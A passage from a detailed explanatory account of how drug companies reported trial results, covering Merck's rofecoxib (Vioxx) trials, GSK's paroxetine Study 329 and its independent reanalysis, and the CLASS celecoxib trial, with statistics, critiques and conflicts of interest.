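| Trial | Internal analysis, April 2001 (rofecoxib, placebo) | Report to the FDA, July 2001 (rofecoxib, placebo) | Period counted in the report to the FDA |
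|---|---|---|---|
| 091 | 13, 3 | 14, 8 | The trial year and three months afterwards |
| 078 | 21, 9 | 15, 9 | While taking the pills and 14 days afterwards |
| Total | 34, 12 | 29, 17 | |

For trial 091, the internal analysis had counted deaths until 14 days after the trial year. Extending the count to three months added one death on rofecoxib and five on placebo. For trial 078, Merck instead left out people who had died more than 14 days after stopping the pills, which removed six deaths on rofecoxib and none on placebo. Both choices favoured the drug, and together they reduced the excess of deaths on rofecoxib from 22 to 12.

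The simple risk ratio fell from about 2.9 to 1.7, with an interval of roughly 0.95 to 3.1. On-treatment counts for both trials would have looked worse for Merck. Its later article on trial 091 gave on-treatment counts of 9 deaths on rofecoxib and 2 on placebo, which would have made the total 24 against 11, a ratio of about 2.2 (interval roughly 1.1 to 4.5). Psaty and Kronmal give three pairs of counts for trial 091 and two for trial 078, which makes six possible totals. Only the total that Merck sent to the FDA has an interval that includes 1. This doesn't prove that anyone chose the periods to get that result, but the report did not clearly explain them.

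FDA staff noticed the higher number of deaths from all causes on rofecoxib anyway, and wrote to Merck about it on 5 December 2001. They calculated that chance would produce such a difference only about once in 40 times (*P* = 0.026). They asked whether the trials' monitoring board and ethics committees knew about the difference, and whether they had commented on the ethics of continuing trial 078.

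Merck replied that these were "small numeric differences" and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". Trial 078 had no monitoring board. Merck had not shown the data to the ethics committees because it did not believe there was a safety issue. It added that the staff monitoring the trial were still blinded.

But Merck had prepared slides for an internal meeting on 6 November, a month before the FDA's letter. The slides pooled data from the two trials and a third, similar one that Merck had stopped early. The risk of death was 2.43 times as high on rofecoxib by the on-treatment method (*P* = 0.015) and 2.56 times as high by intention-to-treat (*P* = 0.001). People at Merck may have believed the difference was due to chance, but their own statistics gave little support for that.

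Trial 078 went on for about two more years, and in 2002 Merck asked participants to consent to an extension. During the additional follow-up, another 20 people taking rofecoxib and 12 taking placebo died. Psaty and Kronmal thought a monitoring board would have stopped the trial early, partly because people on rofecoxib were also more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease (hazard ratio 1.46). Merck gave the FDA the intention-to-treat data in 2003, without detailed analysis or comment.

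The journal articles appeared in 2004 and 2005. Both gave numbers of deaths without statistical tests and described rofecoxib as "well tolerated". The article on trial 091 stated that no deaths were drug-related and listed the 11 it reported under the heading "non-drug related". The article on trial 078, eight of whose 11 authors worked for Merck, reported 24 deaths on rofecoxib and 15 on placebo during treatment, and another 17 and 5 after treatment. Together, these come to 41 deaths in the rofecoxib group and 20 in the placebo group, about twice the risk.

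Kronmal also analysed Merck's data files for both trials through to the end. There were 57 deaths on rofecoxib and 29 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 2.13 (interval 1.36 to 3.33). Cancer deaths were almost equal, at 12 and 11, but 21 people on rofecoxib died of heart disease compared with 6 on placebo. One would expect this pattern if the drug harmed the heart.

Some of the later deaths are hard to attribute to rofecoxib. In trial 078, 12 people died more than 48 weeks after stopping the pills, and 11 of them had been on rofecoxib. The drug leaves the body within days, so it could have caused these deaths only through lasting damage. Without them, the trial's final count is 30 deaths on rofecoxib and 19 on placebo, a ratio of about 1.6 with a confidence interval that includes 1. Merck could reasonably have raised this point in its articles, but it would have had to report the full difference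 first.

### ADVANTAGE

In 1999 Merck also ran ADVANTAGE, a 12-week comparison of rofecoxib and naproxen in more than 5,500 people with osteoarthritis. Lisse and colleagues published the results in 2003 and reported five heart attacks on rofecoxib and one on naproxen. The difference was not statistically significant, because six heart attacks would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time if the drugs were equally risky.

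In April 2005 the *New York Times* reported that three more people on rofecoxib had died of apparent heart problems. That brought the count to eight cases on rofecoxib and one in the comparison group, a split that would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The newspaper had also obtained emails about one of the deaths. A Merck scientist had judged that a heart attack was the probable cause, and a more senior colleague had urged the scientist to call the cause unknown to avoid raising concerns. Lisse told the newspaper that Merck had designed and run the trial and written the first draft of the article.

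ADVANTAGE was too small and short to settle whether rofecoxib was dangerous, but it shows how much a few decisions about individual deaths can matter when there are only six or nine cases. In 2008 Hill and colleagues used court documents to report that Merck's marketing division had designed the trial to serve a marketing goal and had handled its data. Some of these researchers had worked as consultants for people suing Merck.

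### APPROVe and the 18-month claim

Merck withdrew Vioxx (rofecoxib) because of APPROVe, a trial of whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) described 2,586 people who took either 25 mg of rofecoxib a day or a placebo for up to three years. A blinded outside committee confirmed 46 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per hundred person-years, a risk ratio of 1.92 (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Rofecoxib caused about seven extra events for every thousand people who took it for a year.

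APPROVe had an outside safety board, unlike trial 078. On the recommendation of that board and the steering committee, Merck stopped the trial on 30 September 2004, two months early, and withdrew the drug worldwide the same day.

Bresalier and colleagues wrote that the extra risk "became apparent" only after 18 months and that event rates had been similar until then. This mattered in court because many plaintiffs had taken the drug for less time. One man had died of a heart attack after less than a month on Vioxx, according to MM+M. If the risk began at 18 months, VIGOR could not have detected it, since nobody in that trial was followed for more than 13 months. Merck would then still need naproxen to explain VIGOR's result.

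The 18-month claim rested partly on a test of whether the hazard ratio had changed during the trial. The authors had planned to use the logarithm of time in this test, but the analysis used time itself. Using the logarithm raised the *P* value from 0.01 to 0.07, so the evidence for a change was weaker than reported. Merck found the error while reviewing later data, according to The Pharma Letter. In June 2006 the journal published a correction, which, as HealthDay reported, deleted the sentence about similar event rates in the first 18 months.

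New Hampshire Public Radio's *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction* (2006) said the change undermined a key part of Merck's legal defence, though Merck still maintained that the risk began after 18 months. Physician's First Watch (2006) quoted the journal's statistical consultant, who wrote that "one could not conclude" from the data that shorter courses were safe, which is a narrower claim than saying they were dangerous. APPROVe had too few events in its early months to settle the question, although the groups had begun to diverge on heart failure and related problems at about five months, as the original article also reported.

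The results published in 2005 covered events during treatment and up to 14 days afterwards. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*, the trial's final analysis, also includes follow-up of most participants after they had stopped treatment. It reports 59 heart attacks, strokes and related deaths on rofecoxib and 34 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.79 (interval 1.17 to 2.73). The longer count did not greatly change the estimate, unlike in the Alzheimer's trials.

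### The number of people harmed and the lawsuits

Estimates of the total harm vary widely. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, suggest that the drug could have caused 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. They apply APPROVe's estimate of 16 extra events per thousand patients to all 80 million people who used rofecoxib. Their figure is probably much too high, because people in APPROVe took the drug for 2.4 years on average, while many ordinary patients took it for only a few weeks. In 2005 Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

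By early 2006 Merck faced about 9,200 lawsuits, according to CMAJ, and the number later rose much higher. In November 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US claims. It admitted no fault and had won most of the cases that reached juries. In 2011 it agreed to pay another $950 million to resolve a US government investigation, and pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA approved that use. Neither settlement included a finding that Merck had concealed trial data.

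### How early researchers could have seen the risk

Two groups of researchers later worked out what regularly pooling all the trials would have shown at each date. Jüni and colleagues counted heart attacks across 18 trials that compared Vioxx with placebo, naproxen or another painkiller in people with arthritis and similar conditions. In 2009 another group published an analysis of individual patients' data from all 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials, which had enrolled 20,152 people. They counted deaths from any cause along with heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events.

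| What the researchers counted | Data available by | Risk on rofecoxib relative to the alternative | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks, any alternative | End of 2000 | 2.30 | 1.22 to 4.33 |
| Heart attacks, any alternative | End of 2001 | 2.24 | 1.24 to 4.02 |
| Deaths and clotting events, placebo only | December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 |
| Deaths and clotting events, placebo only | June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 |
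| Deaths and clotting events, placebo only | April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 |
| Deaths and clotting events, placebo only | September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 |

Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. Their figure for 2000 rests on 52 heart attacks. Nearly half of these probably came from VIGOR, which had 24 heart attacks in all, used a double dose and had no placebo group. They found little sign that the ratio depended on the comparison drug or the length of the trial, but with so few heart attacks they could easily have missed such differences.

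The argument about naproxen doesn't apply to the placebo comparison, but the early results of that comparison were borderline. The interval for December 2000 ranged from a small benefit to a nearly sixfold risk. By June 2001 the result was on the edge of statistical significance, and the best estimate had fallen to 1.35. This evidence might have led a cautious regulator to restrict the drug or demand a large heart trial. A ban would have been harder to justify if rofecoxib prevented serious stomach bleeding.

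Merck had pooled its own trials at the time and reached a more reassuring result. In November 2001 Konstam and colleagues, five of whom worked for the company, published an analysis of 23 trials. Their main outcome combined heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular, bleeding or unknown causes, and was narrower than the one in the 2009 analysis. They found a risk ratio of 0.84 against placebo, with a confidence interval from 0.51 to 1.38, and a higher risk only against naproxen. The analysis included the two Alzheimer's trials but, as Psaty and Kronmal point out, did not report deaths from all causes. Merck's statistician had calculated those deaths for the Alzheimer's trials seven months earlier.

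Doctors' ordinary records might also have revealed the risk. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used the records of British general practices to study 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure between 1999 and 2004. They first compared these patients with similar users without such an event. Current users had an 18% higher risk than people who had stopped taking the drug (confidence interval 8% to 29%). This method would have given a statistically significant result three years after rofecoxib went on sale in Britain in May 1999.

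They then compared each patient's prescriptions in the three months before the event with those in earlier periods. This removes the effect of factors that stay the same for each person, such as a family history of heart disease. The risk was 83% higher on rofecoxib, and the method would have given a significant result after two years, in May 2001. A Danish study from 2025 that used a similar approach found that 18 months was the earliest point.

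The two-year result may overstate the risk. If doctors are prescribing a new drug more and more often, patients are more likely to be taking it just before a heart attack than in an earlier period, even if it does no harm. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They estimated that the risk was 3.9 times as high in the two-year analysis and 1.8 times as high over the whole period. Such a fall would be expected if growing use had inflated the early figure.

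### Reasons for caution

Several of the people who revealed these findings had worked for plaintiffs in the lawsuits. Plaintiffs' lawyers had paid Kronmal as an expert witness, and the 2009 analysis had several authors who had consulted for plaintiffs. James Wright, who told CMAJ that the *New England Journal* should have acted in 2001, was an expert for five law firms. Psaty had not taken part in the lawsuits but had testified about Vioxx to the US Senate. These ties are a conflict of interest, as are Merck's sales. They matter less for the counts of deaths, which come from Merck's own files, than for judgements about what Merck should have done.

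The choice of documents could also be misleading, because lawyers look for the most damaging pages. The 20 million pages may include others in which Merck staff raised sound objections to the April 2001 analysis. Curfman and colleagues' account of what the authors had deleted from the VIGOR manuscript is still incompatible with Schnitzer's.

The researchers who studied how early the risk was visible all already knew that rofecoxib harms the heart. Someone watching for problems in 2001 would have been following many drugs and many possible side effects, and checking each one repeatedly as new data arrived. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, that many checks produce a lot of false alarms. The evidence on rofecoxib was stronger than the evidence behind a typical alarm, since VIGOR had found a large difference and there was a biological reason to expect one. But a rule strict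 enough to avoid most false alarms might not have flagged it until 2002 or later.

The FDA also had much of the information. It received the VIGOR heart attack data in 2000, discussed the data in public in 2001 and changed the drug's label in 2002. It noticed the excess deaths in the Alzheimer's trials despite the way Merck had counted them, yet the drug stayed on sale for almost three more years, so Merck's secrecy cannot explain the whole delay. But when FDA staff asked about those deaths in December 2001, they did not have the April analysis showing a threefold risk, and neither did the ethics committees responsible for the people still taking the pills.

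## Study 329: a trial reanalysed from its raw records

The researchers who used Merck's court documents mostly compared the company's own counts. In 2015 a group of outside researchers reanalysed Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil in the US and Seroxat in Britain). They read forms that doctors had filled in during the trial, recoded the adverse events themselves, and reached the opposite conclusion to the article that had reported the trial 14 years earlier.

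### The trial and the 2001 article

SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), paid for Study 329. Between 1994 and 1997, doctors at 12 psychiatric centres in the US and Canada enrolled 275 people aged 12 to 18 who had been depressed for at least eight weeks. They randomly assigned 93 to paroxetine, 95 to imipramine (an older antidepressant) and 87 to placebo. Treatment lasted eight weeks and included weekly supportive therapy. The protocol excluded anyone who had a definite plan for suicide, had attempted it during the current episode or had ever attempted it by overdose. Suicidal behaviour should therefore have been rarer in the trial than among depressed teenagers generally.

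The imipramine doses averaged 206 mg a day, which is high for adolescents. In six earlier adult trials that the company had submitted to get paroxetine approved, the average was 140 mg. About a third of the imipramine group left the trial because of side effects. The high doses could make the sponsor's drug look easier to tolerate, as could the high doses of risperidone in trials run by its competitors.

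The psychiatrist Martin Keller and 21 co-authors published the results in July 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*. They concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" (quoted in Doshi, 2015, *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment*).

Healy's *Study 329* (2015) reports that GSK described the trial as negative when it submitted the results to the FDA in 2002, and that the agency agreed. The FDA's reviewer called it "a failed trial" because neither drug had outperformed placebo. That year, US doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents, a use the FDA had never approved. Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens* (2015) takes that figure from the New York attorney general, who sued GSK. The company's marketing,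 however, had claimed that Study 329 showed "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety".

*You Say Retractable, We Say Intractable* (Healy, 2026) describes a company document from October 1998, almost three years before the article appeared. Staff had concluded that neither Study 329 nor a second trial, Study 377, could persuade the FDA that paroxetine worked in minors. They planned to publish the favourable parts of Study 329 because telling doctors that the drug did not work would hurt the company. Healy is a psychiatrist who helped reanalyse the trial and has testified against GSK, so this is an opponent's summary, but the document itself became public at an FDA hearing in February 2004.

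### Who wrote the article

McHenry (2010), in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, uses documents from a lawsuit to argue that the article was ghostwritten. SmithKline Beecham had hired a medical communications firm, Scientific Therapeutics Information. One of the firm's writers produced every draft, starting from a summary of the company's report. The named authors contributed little to the revisions. The published article thanked the writer for "editorial assistance". McHenry, a philosopher, has campaigned for the article's retraction.

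In a September 2015 letter to journalists, which Healy published, nine of the 22 authors denied that the article had been ghostwritten. They wrote that academics had started and designed the study, that GSK had adopted their design with little change, and that the academics had written most of the article "with industry collaboration".

The two sides disagree partly about what "ghostwriting" means. Journals often accept a writer's name in the acknowledgements as sufficient disclosure, while Healy applies the term to any article whose named authors never had access to the data. But they also disagree about who did the work, and the letter cited no drafts or correspondence to support the authors' account. For the reporting of side effects, whether anyone outside the company had checked the patients' records matters more than who typed the drafts, and a writer working from a summary could not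 have checked them.

### How the reanalysts worked

In 2013 an international group of researchers began asking companies to publish their missing trials and correct misleading articles. If a company declined, independent teams would do so instead. GSK declined to correct the article on Study 329, saying that it "accurately reflects the honestly-held views" of its authors and was not false, fraudulent or misleading. Seven researchers then reanalysed the trial, and *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reported the results.

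The researchers who reanalysed the trial followed its original protocol, as amended in 1996, rather than choosing their own outcomes. GSK's clinical study report was already public, with appendices listing each patient's adverse events in the doctors' own words. GSK also gave the researchers the electronic data for each patient and, after long negotiations, about 77,000 pages of case report forms with the names removed.

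The team could read the forms only through a remote desktop, one page at a time, and could not print them. In practice, only one person could do the work. Reading the forms of 93 of the 275 patients took about a thousand hours. These were the 85 patients whom the company had listed as withdrawing and eight others known to have become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing from these forms, in no obvious pattern.

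To code the adverse events, a research assistant copied the doctors' phrases into spreadsheets without the names of the drugs. One researcher then assigned each phrase a MedDRA term, and a second checked it. The team added the drug names only afterwards. The coders could still have been too ready to call events suicidal, but that would have raised the numbers in all three groups.

### The four favourable outcomes

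The reanalysts' efficacy figures matched those in the company's report. The main outcome was the change on the Hamilton depression scale, and the protocol treated a difference of 4 points as clinically meaningful. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. If neither drug had any effect, differences at least this large would arise about one time in five (*P* = 0.20). Paroxetine's advantage over placebo was 1.6 points, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.7 to 3.9. The drug may have had a small benefit, but probably not one as large as 4 points. None of the protocol's other efficacy outcomes showed a significant difference either.

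The claim that paroxetine worked rested on four outcomes that were not in the protocol. Two were single questions about low mood, each taken from a longer scale. The other two were the share of patients doctors rated "much" or "very much" improved, and the share in remission. In July 2026, Healy found that GSK still cited all four on its French website, with *P* values from 0.003 to 0.049.

In their letter, the nine authors said that the academics, not the company, had added these outcomes before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. Specialists had come to doubt that the Hamilton scale suited young patients. The authors also pointed out that their article had reported the unfavourable results.

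Jureidini, Healy and colleagues, who did the reanalysis, find this explanation unconvincing because two of the added outcomes came from the Hamilton scale itself. They make this point in *Study 329*, their reply to a later response from Keller's group. The company's report mentioned an analysis plan written before the unblinding, but neither GSK nor Keller's group ever produced it. The four outcomes also reached significance only in the eighth and final week.

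Jureidini and colleagues count 19 outcomes added to the original eight. With 27 tests, a simple correction for chance findings requires a *P* value below about 0.0019, and none of the four meets it. If only the eight outcomes listed in the article counted, the cut-off would be about 0.006 and one of the four would pass. This correction is too strict when outcomes overlap, as these do. Even so, the evidence for a benefit depends on how many other outcomes the company examined, which readers of the article could not know.

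### The number of adverse events

The reanalysis departed much further from the company's figures on harms. Le Noury and colleagues compared the adverse events in the 2001 article, in the company's report and in their own coding of the report's patient listings. The rates below divide their totals by the number of patients in each group:

| Source | Events on paroxetine (per patient) | Events on placebo (per patient) | Ratio of the rates |
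|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 265 (2.8) | 207 (2.4) | 1.2 |
| Company report | 338 (3.6) | 277 (3.2) | 1.1 |
| Reanalysis | 481 (5.2) | 330 (3.8) | 1.4 |

The company report's totals may be wrong. In the table that Le Noury and colleagues published, the report's categories add up to 459 events on paroxetine and 307 on placebo. The printed totals for these two groups leave out a row of "other" events that the imipramine total includes. With that row added, the report's rates would be 4.9 events per patient on paroxetine and 3.5 on placebo, a ratio of 1.4, the same as in the reanalysis. That would mean most of the missing events were lost between the report and the article.

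Totals also treat a dry mouth and a suicide attempt as equal. The patients who had suicidal thoughts or harmed themselves are a small part of the total but the most important one:

| Source | Patients on paroxetine | Patients on placebo | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 (5.4%) | 1 (1.1%) | 4.7 | 0.6 to 39 |
| Company report | 7 (7.5%) | 1 (1.1%) | 6.5 | 0.8 to 52 |
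| Reanalysis | 11 (11.8%) | 2 (2.3%) | 5.1 | 1.2 to 23 |

There were three such patients on imipramine in the article and the report, and four in the reanalysis. One of those four and one of the two on placebo were only possible cases.

The risk ratio for suicidality is about the same in the article and the reanalysis, but its confidence interval excludes 1 only in the reanalysis. The article's figures imply one extra suicidal patient for every 24 treated with paroxetine, compared with one for every 10 or 11 in the reanalysis. Part of the increase is because the reanalysts also included the weeks in which patients were coming off the drug.

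Other psychiatric problems were also much more common on paroxetine. The reanalysts counted 103 psychiatric events on paroxetine and 24 on placebo, about four times as many per patient. Doctors had rated 32 of the psychiatric events on paroxetine as severe, and 6 of those on placebo. In a summary published in InSight+ (2015), an Australian medical newsletter, two of the reanalysts concluded that severe events of all kinds were more than twice as common on paroxetine.

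### How the events disappeared

The code "emotional lability" hid more suicidal behaviour than any other. Doctors had recorded suicidal thoughts and acts in plain words, but the company's coders changed most of them to this term, which a reader would probably take to mean mood swings. Sharma and colleagues later found suicide attempts coded the same way in other antidepressant trials. The company's own coding dictionary, based on an older FDA system, is no longer available, so outsiders cannot check whether it offered a better term. Healy asked the original investigators for a copy.

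The article listed an adverse event only if it affected at least 5% of a group, or five of the 93 patients on paroxetine. Coders could enter agitation under at least five headings, including anxiety, nervousness and emotional lability, so the cases under each heading could fall below the threshold and be left out of the article, as in the hypothetical back-pain trial.

The article also grouped psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system". This category had 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, or 1.7 times as many per patient. Headaches and dizziness made up 54 of the paroxetine events and 50 of the placebo events. Without them, the counts are 61 and 15, and the ratio rises to 3.8. The company's report had listed headaches under "body as a whole", so someone moved them while preparing the article. Healy asked the authors to explain this.

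The reanalysts also had to choose how to group side effects. They classed all dizziness as a heart or circulation problem, since high doses of imipramine lower blood pressure. This is probably the main reason they counted 44 such problems on paroxetine, compared with 7 in the company's report. They called their grouping provisional and acknowledged that some dizziness, such as dizziness in patients coming off paroxetine, might belong in another category.

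Some adverse events recorded in the case report forms were missing from the company's listings. In the forms they read, Le Noury and colleagues found 159 events among 31 patients on paroxetine, of which the company had transcribed 136. For the 22 patients on placebo, it had transcribed 67 of 77. The company missed 14% of events on paroxetine and 13% on placebo, which looks more like carelessness than an attempt to protect the drug. But about half of the 23 missing events on paroxetine were psychiatric. Le Noury and colleagues did not add these 23 to their total of 481.

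The company's stated reasons for patients' withdrawals hid further cases. Its report listed one overdose but no suicidal behaviour among the reasons for leaving during the eight weeks. It attributed six paroxetine withdrawals to "intercurrent illness", an illness that happens to arise during a trial. After reading the forms, the reanalysts concluded that suicidal thoughts or behaviour had led to five withdrawals on paroxetine, two on imipramine and one on placebo.

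Another 65 patients left at the end of week eight. The company counted them as part of the trial's six-month continuation phase, although none of them took any of the pills for that phase. It said that 44 had left because treatment was not working, but six of these, all on placebo, had improved enough to count as responders. The reanalysts reclassified some of the others as leaving because of side effects. Over both phases, the reanalysis raised the number of paroxetine patients who withdrew because of adverse events from 14 to 19. The number on placebo stayed at six.

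Doctors' opinions about causes made the remaining cases seem less alarming. The 2001 article reported serious adverse events in 11 patients on paroxetine and two on placebo, but said the treating doctors had blamed paroxetine for only one of the 11. In one case, though, a doctor who knew that a suicidal patient was taking placebo judged the event "definitely related" to the study medication because the placebo had failed to help.

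The article also did not separately analyse the period when patients came off the drugs, which lasted 7 to 17 days under the protocol. The reanalysts found that the paroxetine group had 47 adverse events in that period, 15 of them psychiatric, while the placebo group had 10, one of them psychiatric. This pattern suggests withdrawal symptoms, which doctors need to know about because they can be mistaken for a relapse when a teenager stops taking the pills.

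### Objections to the reanalysis

Keller and the other authors who signed the letter objected that MedDRA did not exist when they ran the trial. They agreed that it was an improvement but said that a better method invented later does not discredit earlier work. This is a fair defence of using an older dictionary, but it is less convincing as a defence of the article's wording, because the doctors' notes already described suicidal behaviour and the authors did not need MedDRA to report it. In their later response, they accused the reanalysts of relabelling emotional lability as suicidality. Jureidini and colleagues replied that they had gone back to what the doctors first wrote.

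The letter also criticised Le Noury and colleagues for testing benefits, but not harms, for statistical significance. They had argued that such tests suit the outcome a trial was designed to measure, and that the protocol called for a plain description of adverse events. The critics were right that confidence intervals would have been informative. For suicidal behaviour, the interval of 1.2 to 23 provides some evidence of a higher risk on paroxetine but hardly any information about how much higher.

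The result also depends on judgements about a few patients. Le Noury and colleagues named three cases that another coder might not call suicidal or self-injuring. If all three were on paroxetine and were excluded, the comparison would be eight cases against two, and the confidence interval would again include 1. They published their notes on each case so that others could disagree, but did not measure how often their own coders agreed.

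The team read only a third of the forms and chose patients who had withdrawn or become suicidal, so its finding that the company missed 14% of events among those on paroxetine may not hold for the other patients on the drug. The unread forms may also contain events that would change the comparison. But the totals of 481 and 330 come from listings that covered all 275 patients, so they do not depend on which forms the team read.

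Some of the reanalysts had financial and professional interests in the outcome. Healy had been an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine. A law firm had paid Jureidini to analyse company documents for a class action over Study 329, and some of the team were discussing a book about the trial. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledged that doubts about the 2001 article had brought some of them together. They tried to limit bias by following the company's own protocol, coding blind and publishing their data. Blind coding was the most important safeguard for the analysis of harms, because the protocol named no dictionary for coding them and the team had to choose one.

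GSK responded that the higher risk of suicidal behaviour was "widely known", according to *Seroxat study under-reported harmful effects on young people*, a news report reposted by the Welsh patient charity WAMES. The risk had been on the label for over a decade, so GSK did not believe that the reanalysis affected patient safety. The company also stressed that it had helped the researchers. The label warning protects patients who started treatment after it appeared, but it could not help those who took paroxetine in the three years between the article and the warning.

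The nine authors doubted that any reanalysis could "definitively say they got it right". Healy agreed, and replied that this was why everyone should have access to the data.

### The FDA's review of suicidality

The warning on the label came from an FDA review that pooled 24 placebo-controlled trials of nine antidepressants in about 4,600 children and adolescents with depression or other conditions. The companies had classified suicidal events inconsistently, so the FDA asked Columbia University to assemble a panel of suicide experts. The panel reclassified the events from written descriptions without knowing which treatment each patient had received. Le Noury and colleagues later used the same blinding in their reanalysis of a single trial, Study 329.

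Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin, who worked at the FDA, published the results in 2006. The risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour was 1.95 times as high on the drugs as on placebo (confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98), about 4% compared with 2%. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. In October 2004 the FDA had ordered a boxed warning, its strongest kind, for all antidepressants.

The FDA's ratio is well within the wide interval from Study 329 and close to the odds ratio of 2.4 that Sharma and colleagues calculated for young people from fuller trial records. The true effect of paroxetine is therefore probably closer to a doubling of the risk than to the fivefold increase in Study 329. A small trial that attracts this much attention is more likely than most to have overestimated a risk. But because the studies agree, the excess on paroxetine is hard to dismiss as chance or as an invention of the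 reanalysts.

None of these studies shows whether the drugs cause deaths by suicide, which are too rare for such trials to measure. In *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, the psychiatrists Dawson and Pies (2026) acknowledge legitimate concerns about young patients but argue that the evidence points to no increase in completed suicides among them.

### The dispute over retraction

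The 2001 article remains in print, despite legal settlements over GSK's promotion of paroxetine. The company settled with New York State in 2004, and in 2012 it agreed to pay $3 billion to resolve US civil and criminal charges involving paroxetine and several other drugs, including a charge that it had unlawfully promoted paroxetine for adolescents. Prosecutors also alleged that the company had helped to prepare, publish and distribute a misleading article, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*.

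Jureidini and others had for years been asking the journal to retract the article. Its editors refused, and the authors who signed the 2015 letter called it "pejorative and wrong" to describe the trial as misreported. The case for retraction rests on the article's conclusions and on how it presented suicidal behaviour, not on invented data, since the reanalysts reproduced the company's efficacy results exactly. A prominent correction could in principle have fixed these problems, but the journal did not publish one.

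In August 2025 George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented families of children who died by suicide after taking paroxetine, sued Elsevier, which publishes the journal, and the academy that owns it. He argued that they were breaking consumer protection law by selling a fraudulent article for up to $41.50 a copy.

On 30 September 2025 the journal attached an expression of concern to the article, its first formal notice about the article in 24 years. It alerted readers to "concerns that have been raised" and said that a review was under way. Doshi, who founded the initiative behind the reanalysis, complained that it did not specify the concerns. Murgatroyd and Jureidini believed the lawsuit had prompted the notice. The academy declined to discuss the review.

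A judge dismissed the suit on 24 March 2026 without considering whether the article was misleading. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia held in its *Order* (2026) that Murgatroyd had no right to sue under the law. That law lets people sue over goods they bought to test, but Murgatroyd had bought the article for use in a book. The judge also ruled that an article about paroxetine is not a consumer good, although the drug itself is. Murgatroyd remained free to file a new case.

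Murgatroyd also complained to three services that index medical journals. *Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation* (Murgatroyd, 2026) asked the US National Library of Medicine to reconsider its listing of the journal. The journal had not finished its review when Retraction Watch published *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* in April 2026. According to Healy, it had still not retracted the article by mid-July. By then, a court had rejected the academy's claim for more than $100,000 in legal fees from Murgatroyd, who was preparing another suit.

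Researchers reviewing the evidence on antidepressants can discount the article without waiting for the journal to act. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, rated Study 329 at high risk of bias because of the reanalysis and concerns about selective reporting. They excluded it from their main analysis, which required verifiable raw final scores.

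## Other reanalyses, including those that supported the company

Much of what outsiders know about Vioxx and Study 329 comes from lawsuits. Lawyers and critics choose trials they already suspect, so these two cases cannot show how often companies' accounts are wrong. Researchers have also re-examined the data on other products, and the results did not always count against the company.

### Six months of a longer trial

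Celecoxib (Celebrex), a rival of Vioxx, was also supposed to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. Its maker, Pharmacia, paid for a trial called CLASS, published in the journal JAMA in September 2000. The article compared celecoxib with ibuprofen and diclofenac over six months in 8,059 people with arthritis. The yearly rate of ulcer complications such as bleeding was 0.76% on celecoxib and 1.45% on the older drugs, a difference that was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.09). When the authors also counted ulcers that caused symptoms without complications, the rates were 2.08% and 3.54% (*P* = 0.02). They concluded that celecoxib caused fewer ulcers and complications combined.

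*Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?* (Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe, 2002) used FDA documents to explain that CLASS was really two longer trials. One compared celecoxib with ibuprofen for up to 15 months, and the other with diclofenac for up to 12. The length mattered because the FDA was concerned that blocking COX-2 might slow ulcer healing. The protocol set complications alone as the main outcome and allowed the company to claim an advantage only if celecoxib beat the older drugs combined and then each of them separately.

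Almost all the complications in the second half of the trials occurred in people taking celecoxib. *Older people should NOT be prescribed 'coxibs' in place of conventional NSAIDs* (Jüni and Dieppe, 2004) gives risk ratios after 12 months of 1.10 against diclofenac (confidence interval 0.47 to 2.58) and 0.54 against ibuprofen (0.20 to 1.47). The intervals are too wide to show that celecoxib was no better, but they do not support the article's conclusion either.

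The trial's authors had the longer results when they submitted the article, but did not give them to JAMA. *Manipulation of data in favour of COX-2-inhibitors in CLASS and VIGOR*, published by arznei-telegramm, reports that the accompanying editorial's author also received only the six-month data. The trial's authors replied that patients with stomach trouble had dropped out faster from the groups taking older drugs. They argued that these patients were the most likely to develop complications, so later comparisons would be unfair to celecoxib. Jüni and colleagues answered that patients had left at a fairly steady rate, with no jump after six months, and that no robust evidence showed those who left were at higher risk. Even if the trial's authors had been right, they could have reported the full results and explained why they trusted the first six months more.

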